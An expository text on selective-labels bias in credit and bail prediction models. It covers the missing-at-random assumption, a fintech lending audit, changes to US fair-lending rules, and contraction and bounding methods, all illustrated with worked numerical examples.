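Assumption 1 conditions on both X and A, but many lenders have to predict from X alone. US law, for example, forbids lenders to consider an applicant's race or sex in credit decisions. If past approvals depended on A, a model that leaves out A can learn the wrong score even when Assumption 1 holds.

### Why the group belongs among the conditions

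Suppose loan officers used to hold one group to a stricter standard, and the two groups repay at different rates even when their recorded facts X are identical. Comparing people with the same X and the same group A removes the effect of the officers' preference. If we match people only on X, the favoured group is overrepresented among those who got loans, so the borrowers' repayment rate differs from the rate we would see if everyone with that X had got a loan.

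Call everyone with the same X a profile, whatever their group, so that a profile with two groups consists of two cells. The blind score of a profile is P(Y=1 | x), the share of its members who would repay. A model trained on borrowers without A learns the repayment rate among the profile's borrowers:

P(Y=1 | x, Z=1) = Σ_a P(Y=1 | x, a, Z=1) × P(A=a | x, Z=1)

Under MAR, the first factor in each term is the group's own Bayes score, P(Y=1 | x, a). The learned blind score is therefore an average of the group scores, weighted by each group's share of the profile's borrowers. The true blind score averages the same group scores but weights them by each group's share of the profile's applicants:

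P(Y=1 | x) = Σ_a P(Y=1 | x, a) × P(A=a | x)

With two groups, a and b, subtracting the second line from the first gives the error:

error = (a's score − b's score) × (a's share of borrowers − a's share of applicants)

Take a profile of 1,000 applicants, 500 from each group. Group a repays at 90% and group b at 70%.

| | Group a | Group b | Whole profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 450 of 500 (90%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
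| Borrowers who repay, if the lender approved 90% of a and 30% of b | 405 of 450 (90%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 510 of 600 (85%) |
| Borrowers who repay, if the lender approved 60% of each | 270 of 300 (90%) | 210 of 300 (70%) | 480 of 600 (80%) |

In the second row, each group's own score is still right, but the blind score is 0.85 when it should be 0.80. Group a makes up three-quarters of the borrowers but only half of the applicants, and the two groups' scores differ by 0.2, so the error is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. In the third row, approval did not depend on group given X, and the blind score is correct.

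The selection ratio also shows that labels can be MAR given X and A but MNAR given X alone. It equals 1 within each cell, but 1.42 in the profile as a whole, where 64% of those who would repay got loans, compared with 45% of those who would default.

Selection pulls the learned score towards the repayment rate of the group that the lender favoured. In this example, it makes the blind model overrate members of group b by 15 points instead of 10. If the group that officers mostly turned away had been more likely to repay, the learned score would have been 0.75, and the model would have underrated that group by 15 points instead of 10.

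A lender that knows everyone's group can correct the error by weighting borrowers in group a by 1/0.9 and those in group b by 1/0.3, then training a model that doesn't use group as an input.

### The blind score in the simulated lender

Kallus and Zhou simulate a lender that also uses a blind score. In their simulation, equalising error rates on approved loans left residual unfairness among applicants. They describe the score as the same among borrowers and applicants "by construction", which is exactly true only if approval did not depend on group given X. Their formula is ambiguous on this point, because the left-hand side is the chance of approval given X alone, but the coefficients on the right have a group subscript.

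If the subscript is intended, an applicant's chance of approval equals their chance of repaying, group included. Write p₀ and p₁ for that chance in the two groups at a given X, w for the underprivileged group's share of applicants there, and m for the true blind score, which is the weighted average of p₀ and p₁. The learned blind score then exceeds the true one by

w(1 − w)(p₁ − p₀)² / m.

This quantity is the variance of the repayment chance between the groups, divided by its mean, so the error can never be negative. It is also very small, averaging under 0.001 over all applicants. For applicants with a value of 1 on both standardised scales, the two groups are equally common and would repay at 50% and 56%. The learned score there is 0.5329 and the true one is 0.5311. The error reaches about 0.02 for someone with −3 on both scales, but that is five standard deviations from the centre of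 either group, and a simulation of 100,000 people would almost certainly contain no such person. On this reading the invariance is approximate, but the simulation's conclusions still hold because they come from much larger differences in the mix of applicants and borrowers.

### An audit of 79,251 loans

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited a large US fintech platform that makes unsecured personal loans online without using race or sex in its decisions. Software alone decides approvals and pricing. The main dataset covers 79,251 three-year loans that the platform funded in 2019, with every monthly repayment and all the variables in the lender's risk model. The lender did not record race or sex, so the platform estimated the probability of each from applicants' names, using a standard method that combines surname with address for race.

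The researchers compared the annual return on loans to each group. If a lender charges every borrower according to their true risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same, and a group whose loans earn more is paying too much for its risk. Default rates would be less informative, because a lender that predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone below a 10% chance of default can still see different default rates across groups if their borrowers' risks are distributed differently below that cutoff.

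Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, and loans to women 9.1%. Black borrowers paid a higher average annual percentage rate than White borrowers (20.2% against 19.4%), but not by enough to offset their higher default rate (13.4% against 10.7%). The lender did not intend these lower returns. It sets higher target returns for riskier borrowers, and its targets for Black and male borrowers were among the highest.

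Coots and colleagues trace the gaps partly to the risk model. The lender withheld its risk score, so they trained a substitute on the same variables, which exclude race and sex. The substitute was well calibrated for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, meaning that predicted default rates matched actual ones. It noticeably underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. This is indirect evidence about the lender's own model, but actual defaults support it. Among borrowers charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men.

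When the researchers added the race and sex estimates to the substitute, its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. Its ability to rank borrowers hardly changed, with the chance that it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer going from 66.5% to 66.7%. Even so, they calculated that switching to the second model would cut approvals of Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raise approvals of women by 1.5 points. The average interest rate would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men.

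### Omission and selection

Two errors can make a blind score wrong for a group. The first comes from omitting A and would occur even if the lender knew everyone's outcome. In the example, the true blind score of 0.80 is 10 points too low for group a and 10 points too high for group b. The second comes from selection, which moved the blind score from 0.80 to 0.85.

The audit measured the first. With two groups, a blind score differs from a group's own default rate by the gap between the two groups' rates times the other group's share of the sample. The error is therefore larger for the smaller group, which fits the finding for Black borrowers, who were about 10% of the sample. Men and women were closer in number, so their errors should be similar in size, yet the substitute was accurate for men. Borrowers of unknown sex may be part of the reason. They were 17% of the sample and defaulted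 at 12.3%, closer to the men's 11.8% than to the women's 10.5%, which pulls the blind score towards the men's rate.

Coots and colleagues do not test for selection bias, and their calibration check could not have detected it, because both the training data and the outcomes for the check came from funded loans. An auditor who saw only the 600 borrowers in the second row of the table above would find that the model predicted 85% repayment and 85% repaid. The auditor would see the errors by group, 5 and 15 points, but could not tell that the right blind score for applicants is 0.80. The model that includes race and sex is likewise calibrated for funded borrowers, but whether it is right for applicants depends on MAR. The extra women it would approve are refused by a blind model, so the projection assumes that the fitted curve still holds for them.

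At the approval stage, MAR is more plausible here than for most lenders, because no loan officer could act on information outside the record and the researchers have every variable in the risk model. If approval depended only on those variables, it was also independent of group given X, so selection at this stage doesn't bias the blind score.

But a loan enters the data only if the applicant accepts the offer. In a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, 14.7% of approved applicants accepted. The rate was 13.4% for White applicants, 16.4% for Black applicants and 18.8% for Hispanic applicants, and 15.4% for women and 13.8% for men. So even if a lender never considers race, its borrowers with a given profile can have a different racial mix from its applicants with that profile.

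The resulting error in the blind score is probably small. Suppose a profile had equal numbers of approved Black and White applicants, who accepted loans at rates of 16.4% and 13.4%, and whose default rates differed by the 2.7 points seen among the funded loans. Black applicants would then be 55% of the borrowers instead of 50%, and the blind score would be off by 0.05 × 2.7, or about 0.14 of a percentage point. These are overall rates from two different periods, and the differences within a profile could be larger or smaller. The error could also be larger if acceptance depends on whether the applicant would repay, because then each group's own score would be wrong as well.

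Coots and colleagues did examine acceptance, but to test whether the gaps in returns arose because men and Black borrowers were better at shopping around and took only favourable offers. They fitted a linear regression to funded borrowers, predicting a loan's return from the borrower's risk score, the loan amount and the interest rate, then applied it to all approved applicants as though everyone had accepted. The gaps remained, but Coots and colleagues acknowledge that some of the predictions involve extrapolation. The exercise assumes that people who declined would have performed like funded borrowers with the same score, amount and rate, which is close to assuming MAR.

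They also note that their test would miss a kind of discrimination. If a lender refused a random subset of minority applicants and offered fair terms to the rest, returns would look equal across groups. A score trained separately on each group would also be correct. Only a blind score trained on those loans would be distorted, because the refusals would change each group's share of the loans.

### What US lenders may collect and use

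The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Congress passed the Act in 1974 and extended it in 1976, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* bars a lender from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless another law permits or requires it. A statistically sound scoring system may use age as a predictor, as long as applicants aged 62 or over do not lose points for their age. A lender can therefore condition on age, within that limit, but not on race or sex.

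The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally forbid a lender to ask about race or sex. But mortgage lenders must collect this information so that regulators can monitor them, and any lender may ask for it to test its own compliance, as long as it tells applicants that they need not answer. Lenders covered by a separate rule on small-business credit must ask about the owners of the business, though the CFPB narrowed that rule in May 2026 and does not require compliance until 1 January 2028.

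These limits complicate the repair described earlier. A mortgage lender knows the race and sex of most applicants, including those it refused, so it can check whether a group's share of borrowers in a profile matches its share of applicants. A personal-loan lender normally has to infer both from names. A lender that has the data might still hesitate to weight its training cases by race, even for a model that doesn't use race as an input, because the ban on considering race covers "any aspect" of the transaction and the rules on evaluating applications do not mention training data.

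The rules on the effects of neutral models changed in 2025 and 2026, while the prohibition on using race and sex stayed the same. Regulation B had long recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without adequate justification. In April 2025 an executive order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on 22 April, removed this liability from the regulation on the ground that the Act's text contains no language about effects. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied on congressional reports from the 1970s to reach the opposite view. The new rule took effect on 21 July, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation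 B*. A neutral criterion now breaches the regulation only if someone designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or harm a protected group.

The rule also closed one of the few ways a lender could lawfully consider race or sex. Special purpose credit programmes serve people who would probably not get credit on ordinary terms, and could previously require participants to share a protected characteristic. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that this characteristic can no longer be race, colour, national origin or sex.

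Coots and colleagues, writing before the final rule, described a conflict between two legal duties: a blind model might be unlawful because of its disparate impact, while the model that corrects its errors is unlawful because it uses race and sex. For personal loans, Regulation B now contains only the second prohibition. A lender whose blind model unintentionally misprices loans to women does not breach the regulation, but it may not add sex to the model to correct the prices. Mortgages are different because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also allows them.

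The change may not last. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations sued in federal court to overturn it. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

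## Bail judges who see more than the file records

The software in the fintech audit could use only recorded variables to decide who got approved, but a bail judge can also use information that isn't in the file. Soon after an arrest, a US judge decides what happens to the defendant until the trial. The judge can release the defendant without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set an amount of money to post as bail, or detain them in jail (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). The file gives the charge, past convictions and any missed court dates. The judge also watches the defendant, hears the lawyers and may notice whether relatives have come to court.

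For bail, Y = 1 means the defendant would return to court if released, and Z = 1 means the defendant went free before trial. Kallus and Zhou count bail among the settings where MAR is appropriate, but a judge can see things missing from the file that help predict the outcome.

### What a true impression does to the data

For example, a group of 1,000 defendants might have identical files, and 800 of them would return to court if released. The judge releases those who seem reliable, who include three-quarters of the people who would return and a quarter of those who wouldn't.

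| | Would return | Would not return | Share returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants in the cell | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Released | 600 | 50 | 92% |
| Detained | 200 | 150 | 57% |

The selection ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which raises the odds of appearing in court from a true 4 to 1 to 12 to 1 among the released. A model trained on these cases gives everyone in the cell a score of 92%, when the right score is 80%. The error is largest for the people the judge detained. If a court used the model to free all 350 of them, it would expect 27 to miss court, but 150 would miss it.

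The same error makes the model look better than it is when compared with the judge. An analyst who assumes that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same file will conclude that the judge jailed 350 people who each had a 92% chance of returning.

A judge who relies on an unrecorded cue for a bad reason still violates the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption if the cue is related to the outcome. Suppose a judge distrusts people in shabby clothes and detains them more often. This is a poor reason to jail anyone, but shabby clothes go with poverty, and poor defendants may miss court because they can't pay for transport or take a day off work. If the file does not record income, the defendants this judge releases will be more likely to appear in court than the detained ones with the same file would have been.

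### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Labels are selective when the decisions under study also determine which outcomes are observed. The term applies whether or not MAR holds, but the paper focuses on the harder case, in which the decision-makers know things that the analyst doesn't.

Its solution, called contraction, relies on two facts about courts. Many courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so each judge's caseload has about the same mix of defendants, even in traits missing from the files. Some judges also release many more people than others. The following example of the method uses invented numbers.

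1. Find the most lenient judge. This judge had 1,000 cases and released 900 defendants, of whom 130 missed court.
2. Use the model, trained on other judges' cases, to rank those 900 by predicted risk.
3. Choose a stricter release rate to imitate, say 70%. Remove the 200 riskiest defendants from the list, which leaves 700.
4. Count how many of the 700 missed court, say 60. The failure rate is 60 out of the 1,000 cases, or 6%.
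5. Compare this with a judge who really did release 700 out of 1,000. If 100 of that judge's defendants missed court, the failure rate was 10%, and the model did better at the same release rate.

The count includes only missed appearances that happened, so the analyst does not have to guess what any detained defendant would have done. Selection may make the model's scores badly wrong, but that only worsens the ranking, and contraction measures how well the ranking performs.

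The method cannot evaluate rules more lenient than the most lenient judge. It also evaluates the model only in combination with that judge, who detains 100 people before the model chooses 200 more to detain. Suppose the model alone would release 40 of those 100. To keep to 700 releases, it would then free 660 of the judge's 900, of whom, say, 55 missed court. The outcomes of the other 40 are unknown, so the model's own failure rate is somewhere between 5.5% and 9.5%. Contraction gives 6%, a single value from that range, as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) observe in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*. For similar reasons, *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls the method a heuristic. In this example even 9.5% is better than the stricter judge's 10%, but with a smaller gap or a less lenient starting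 judge, the comparison would not show whether the model is better.

### New York City, 2008 to 2013

The same five researchers applied the idea on a large scale in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018). They used about 555,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013, in which judges had released about 74% of the defendants. About 15% of those released failed to appear in court. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so it was the main outcome, labeled "crime" in the paper for short. The researchers trained an algorithm on the released defendants, using the charge, the criminal record and age, but not race or sex.

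"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" groups judges into fifths by leniency and uses the releases of the most lenient fifth to evaluate an algorithm. Stricter judges jailed more people and had fewer missed appearances. The algorithm could match their reduction in missed appearances by jailing only 48.2% as many additional people. If it jailed as many additional people as they did, its reduction was 75.8% larger.

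The best-known numbers in the paper come from a simulation in which the algorithm replaces all the judges. Crime falls by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or the number jailed falls by up to 41.9% with no change in crime. These figures require more assumptions than contraction does, because the algorithm releases some people whom judges detained, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. They first assumed that detained defendants would behave like released ones with the same recorded facts, which is MAR. They then repeated the calculation assuming that detained defendants were riskier than that, by increasing amounts. The gains shrink as the assumed extra risk grows. But lenient judges had released many of the sort of defendant whom stricter judges jailed, which limits how much riskier the jailed defendants could have been.

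One finding does not depend on MAR. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. If judges had good private information about this group, they would have used it to release the safest people, but 56.3% of those they released failed to appear.

### Is the impression worth anything?

A judge's unrecorded impressions might be noise. Suppose that in the cell of 1,000 defendants, seeming reliable has nothing to do with being reliable, so the judge releases 65% of those who would return and 65% of those who would not. The released group is as large as before, but the selection ratio is 1, and the model learns the correct 80%. Noise also helps with overlap, because if every judge decided strictly by the file, some cells would have no released defendants and so no labels. Inconsistent decisions give some defendants in those cells a label.

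Kleinberg and colleagues found signs that what judges see beyond the file does not improve their decisions. They trained a second model to predict what a judge would do with each file, then simulated a court that followed the predictions. This "predicted judge" outperformed the real ones. If judges departed from their usual practice because they knew something useful about the defendant, removing the departures should have made the decisions worse.

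Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who can override an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and seem to have used relevant private information more. The less skilled judges also overreacted to striking events. In the chart accompanying NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the less skilled judges' release rate is about 12 percentage points lower two work periods after such an event, while the skilled judges' rate hardly changes. A dip like this is close to ideal for someone training a model, because the timing of a hearing affects a defendant's chance of release but is unrelated to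 whether he or she would return to court.

So MAR may be nearly right for most of these judges and wrong for about a tenth of them. Even for the majority, "no better than random" is an average over many kinds of case. A judge who does better than random with young defendants and worse with older ones could look no better than random overall while violating MAR in both groups, in opposite directions.

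Other evidence is more favourable to judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed an experiment that randomised whether the judge saw a risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the risk score would have made them less accurate. In the commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) credits the study with improving on the heuristics that researchers use for selective labels. The score was a simple one based on a few recorded facts, so a judge could beat it by reading the rest of the file, without any private impressions. The result is therefore only weak evidence against MAR for a model that uses the whole file.

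*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga et al., 2018) proposes filling in missing labels where experts agree, on the premise that the experts know something about the outcome. Some kinds of defendant are never released, perhaps because the law makes them ineligible for bail, so overlap fails. If judges consistently detain a certain kind of defendant, the method records the bad outcome for those cases in the training data, as though it had been observed. This fills the gap in overlap, but only by assuming that the judges are right. If they detain people because of a shared prejudice or a rule unrelated to risk, the labels will record bad outcomes that might never have happened.

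A medical example shows the danger. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients hospitalized after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered, usually because doctors withdrew or limited life support, or because another condition killed the patient first. Earlier researchers often counted all such patients as non-recoveries, so models trained on those labels largely learned to predict when doctors would withdraw or limit life support.

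Shen and colleagues instead used three to five expert estimates for each patient whose outcome was uncertain. The experts had read a summary of the case and estimated the patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. Several models ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well but gave very different probabilities for the uncertain ones. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known cases. The experts' estimates can't replace the missing outcomes, because a written summary may leave out the same bedside observations that influenced the original decision.

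### What the data can establish without MAR

Random assignment of defendants to judges lets an analyst check MAR and limit the error if it fails. Suppose the judge who reads demeanour has a more lenient colleague who sees another 1,000 defendants from the same cell and releases 900, of whom 130 miss court.

The failure rate among released defendants is 7.7% for the strict judge (50 of 650) and 14.4% for the lenient one (130 of 900). If both judges' labels were MAR, both rates would estimate the failure rate of the whole cell. Apart from chance, they can differ only if at least one judge uses information that is not in the file. Equal rates would not prove that MAR holds, because two judges who are equally lenient and equally perceptive would also have equal rates.

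The two caseloads also narrow down the true failure rate. Of the strict judge's 1,000 defendants, 50 are known to have missed court and 350 have unknown outcomes, so the rate is between 5% and 40%. For the lenient judge it is between 13% and 23%. Because defendants were assigned at random, both caseloads have the same true rate, which must therefore lie between 13% and 23%. It is actually 20%. Rambachan and colleagues use this calculation for each kind of case, taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound across all the judges. Most of the precision comes from the most lenient judge, who leaves the fewest outcomes unknown.

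Many datasets have no random assignment. For these, Rambachan and colleagues ask the analyst to state how different the unlabelled cases might be. They define a confounding function δ(x), the failure rate among detained defendants with covariates x minus the rate among released defendants with the same covariates. Then

failure rate at x = rate among the released + (share detained) × δ(x).

In the strict judge's cell, 42.9% of the detained defendants would fail if released, compared with 7.7% of those who were released, so δ is 35.2 points. The formula gives an overall failure rate of 7.7 + 0.35 × 35.2 = 20%. MAR is the special case δ(x) = 0. Without any assumption, δ can take any value that keeps the detained group's rate between 0 and 100%.

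Between those extremes, the analyst can assume that the detained fail at no more than Γ times the rate of the released. Rambachan and colleagues prefer this limit on outcomes to the more common limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the decision, because it is hard to reason about what a past judge was thinking. The analyst still has to justify the choice of Γ. In the cell above the correct Γ is 5.6, even though the judge's impression was right only three times in four. An analyst who chose 1.5, thinking it generous, would put the cell's failure rate at 9% or less, when it is 20%.

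Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, where the outcome was default within five months. If MAR holds, the chance that a benchmark credit score ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer is 63.7%. If unfunded applicants could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same covariates, that chance could be between 57.5% and 70.5%. Under MAR, the score's mean squared error is 0.169 for applicants with below-median incomes and 0.136 for the rest, which suggests that the score is less accurate for poorer people. That conclusion holds until the limit on how much likelier unfunded applicants are to default, Γ, reaches 1.69. For this comparison, the researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones, which is reasonable if the bank does all the selecting.

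*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* instead examines whether anyone can show, without knowing the missing outcomes, that a tool already in use is worse than it needs to be. It measures accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how much the share of people who get each decision differs between groups. The fairness gap is known exactly because it depends only on the tool's decisions, but accuracy isn't, because nobody knows whether the tool would have been right about unlabelled people.

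The solution is to assume, in the existing tool's favor, that it is right about everyone without a label. Suppose a tool recommends releasing everyone in two cells of 1,000 defendants each.

| | Released and missed court | Released and returned | Detained, outcome unknown | Most favourable error count for "release all" | Error count for "detain all" on the same assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
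| Cell 1 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Cell 2 | 300 | 100 | 600 | 300 | 700 |

In cell 1, detaining everyone makes fewer errors than the tool whatever the missing outcomes are, even if all 200 detained people would have returned. In cell 2, the failure rate among the released is also 75%, but the tool could be more accurate, depending on the missing outcomes. The paper proves that if any alternative beats the existing tool under this assumption, taking fairness into account, then a single alternative algorithm is more accurate for both groups and at least as fair whatever the missing outcomes are.

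Under MAR, by contrast, both cells have a true failure rate of 75%, so detaining everyone is the more accurate choice in both. If the labels also satisfy strict overlap, meaning that the chance of a label always stays above some fixed positive number, the analyst can reweight the labelled cases to recover the full frontier of best combinations of accuracy and fairness, however each is measured.

### When the defendant has to find the money

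When a judge sets money bail, the defendant either posts the amount or stays in jail, so the judge alone does not decide who goes free.

Suppose a judge uses only the file and sets bail at $2,000 for all 1,000 defendants in the cell, 800 of whom would return to court. Some have savings, or relatives who will put up the money and who may also remind them of the court date and drive them there. If 60% of those who would return can post bail, but only 30% of the others can, the people released are 480 who would return and 60 who would not. The share returning is 89% among the released, compared with 80% in the cell. The selection ratio is 2, although the judge used nothing outside the file.

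The ratio could also fall below 1, because a defendant who plans to leave town has a strong reason to pay whatever bail is set.

The chance that a case gets a label is the chance that the judge offers release times the chance that the defendant then takes it up. This holds for good and bad cases alike, so the ratios between their chances at each step multiply. If the judge's impressions produce a ratio of 1.5 and posting bail produces a ratio of 2 among those who get the offer, the overall ratio is 3. If the second ratio is two-thirds, the overall ratio is 1, and the labels are MAR even though both steps depend on the outcome. An analyst who concludes that the judges' impressions are noise has therefore checked only one of the two steps. The New York study treated the decision as a choice between release and jail, which combines them.

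Money bail also changes the outcome. A defendant who would have skipped court after a free release may turn up to recover the $2,000, so whether a defendant would return if released can depend on the amount. This weakens the methods that rely on random assignment, because they assume that the judge affects who goes free but not how released defendants behave. If one judge sets high bail and another releases people on a promise to return, some of the difference between their failure rates may come from the deposits.

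Lending has an equivalent second step, because an approved applicant can turn the loan down. Rambachan and colleagues write that a researcher may understand well how a bank decides whom to offer a loan but still find it hard to reason about why applicants accept.

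## Applicants who accept another lender's offer

A defendant who cannot post bail stays in jail, but a loan applicant who turns down an approval often has an offer from another lender. Kallus and Zhou note this exception to MAR in a single sentence, but it can make the score badly wrong even when the lender uses only the information in the file.

### Four steps to a label

*A Causal Perspective on Loan Pricing* (Bockel-Rickermann, Verboven and colleagues, 2023) describes a lending process in which a customer approaches several banks. Each bank gathers information and either refuses or names a price, and the customer then accepts one of the offers or none. A bank gets a label only if the customer accepts its offer and keeps the loan until it ends in repayment or default.

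From one lender's point of view, then, a person has to apply, get approval, accept the offer and stay. As with money bail, the chance of a label is the product of the chances at each step:

P(Z=1 | y, x, a) = P(applies | y, x, a) × P(approved | applies, y, x, a) × P(accepts | approved, y, x, a) × P(stays | accepts, y, x, a)

The selection ratio is therefore a product as well:

selection ratio = r(apply) × r(approve) × r(accept) × r(stay),

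where each r is a good person's chance of passing that step divided by a bad person's, among those who reached it. For a bank that wants to score its applicants, the population is the applicants themselves, so r(apply) drops out.

If software approves loans using only X and A, r(approve) is 1, and the lender can guarantee this by following its own rules. The labels are then MAR only if r(accept) × r(stay) is also 1, and those two ratios depend on borrowers and other lenders.

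The cell must also be defined by facts recorded before anyone makes a decision. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which uses public data from the American online lender LendingClub, notes that the credit department may have reduced the amount recorded for a funded loan, while a refused application shows the amount requested. Two people who filled in identical forms can therefore end up in different cells if the cells use loan amount.

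### A thousand approved applicants

A lender approves 1,000 applicants with identical files, of whom 800 would repay. Half of those 800 and a tenth of the other 200 accept another lender's offer.

| | Would repay | Would default | Share repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Leave for another lender | 400 | 20 | 95% |
| Take the loan | 400 | 180 | 69% |

Although the lender did nothing that depended on the outcome, it sees 400 of its 580 loans repaid and gives the cell a score of 69%, when the correct score for the people it approved is 80%. The ratio r(accept) is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, which turns repayment odds of 4 to 1 into 2.2 to 1.

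Credit analysts call MAR at this step "no adverse selection." Oliver and Thaker (2011), in *Adverse Selection and Non-Take Inference with Coherent Risk and Response Scoring*, define it as the case where people who take an offer default at the same rate as everyone who received it, given the recorded facts and the interest rate. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the takers' default rate to the whole group's equals the ratio of the acceptance rate among applicants who would default to the whole group's. In the example, both ratios are 1.55 (31% to 20%, and 90% to 58%).

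Oliver and Thaker also show why a lender struggles to notice the problem. In their illustration, 1,500 people receive offers, 300 accept, and 50 of those default, although the lender's risk score had predicted about 35. Riskier people may have been more likely to accept, or the score may have been wrong. If the odds of repayment were 5 to 1 among all 1,500, as they were among the 300 who accepted, there was no selection. If they were 10 to 1, then 37% of the people who would default accepted, compared with 18% of those who would repay, and selection explains about half of the defaults. The lender cannot tell what the odds were because the other 1,200 people never borrowed from it. Estimating how those people would have repaid is called "non-take inference". It is the counterpart of reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid.

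A lender that trained its score on earlier takers would have even less warning, because the score would have predicted 50 defaults and 50 people defaulted.

On the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted, and the repayment outcomes of the rest were missing. Without further assumptions, the repayment rate of all approved applicants could therefore lie anywhere in an interval 85 percentage points wide. They estimated that returns would fall if everyone accepted, and explained that lower-risk borrowers often walk away or shop for better terms. But their estimate relied on an assumption close to MAR, so it could detect safer people leaving only if the risk score, loan amount and interest rate showed that they were safer, and that kind of leaving is compatible with MAR.

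Phillips and Raffard (2011), in *Price-Driven Adverse Selection in Consumer Lending*, distinguish two kinds of adverse selection that result when a lender raises its price. "Direct" adverse selection is a shift in the risk scores of the people who borrow, and "indirect" adverse selection is a change in risk among borrowers with the same score. If the score captures everything relevant in the file, only the indirect kind violates MAR. A lender can see the direct kind immediately, but the indirect kind may take months or years to appear as defaults.

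### The group with better options

Suppose a second group of 1,000 approved applicants has the same files, and 800 of them would also repay. Rival lenders compete less for this group, so only a tenth of its good applicants and a tenth of its bad ones leave.

| | Good applicants who leave | Bad applicants who leave | Loans taken | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group a (better options) | 400 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 580 | 400 (69%) |
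| Group b (fewer options) | 80 of 800 | 20 of 200 | 900 | 720 (80%) |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, but group a looks riskier because many of its good applicants accept another lender's offer. A lender with a cut-off of 75% would approve everyone in group b and refuse everyone in group a. The refusal would matter little to the 400 good applicants in group a who were leaving anyway, but it would harm the 400 who wanted this loan and may have had no better offer.

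A model that leaves out group membership predicts a 76% chance of repayment for everyone, since 1,120 of the 1,480 loans were repaid. This is too low for the applicants in both groups. An auditor who checked the predictions against the loans would find them 7 points too high for group a and 4 points too low for group b. The auditor might conclude that the model favours group a, although the applicants in the two groups are the same.

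In the fintech audit, White applicants accepted offers less often than Black applicants. If the White applicants who declined were mostly low-risk, White borrowers would be riskier than White applicants as a whole. The gap in default rates between Black and White applicants with the same file would then be wider than the gap among borrowers. But acceptance rates alone do not show whether the applicants who declined were low-risk.

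Selection by applicants also undermines the assumption that Rambachan and colleagues made about the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, that unfunded applicants were at least as risky as funded ones with the same file. Unfunded applicants include people who turned the bank down, and the researchers give a competitor's offer as an example of a hidden factor. In group a, 5% of those who left would have defaulted, compared with 31% of those who stayed. An analyst who assumed that the leavers were at least as risky as the stayers would conclude that the true default rate was at least 31%, when it is 20%. The method also allows the analyst to assume that the missing people may be safer, as the researchers do in their simulations. The choice of assumption matters because only about a third of the 372,346 applications were funded.

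### When the bad applicants leave

The bias can also run in the other direction. Oliver and Thaker think good applicants are likely to be over-represented among those who accept low-priced loans offered to low-risk borrowers. According to Competition Policy International's *Competition Policy in Selection Markets*, financial markets often have "advantageous selection", in which the riskiest customers are the least likely to apply and do so only for teaser rates and low down payments.

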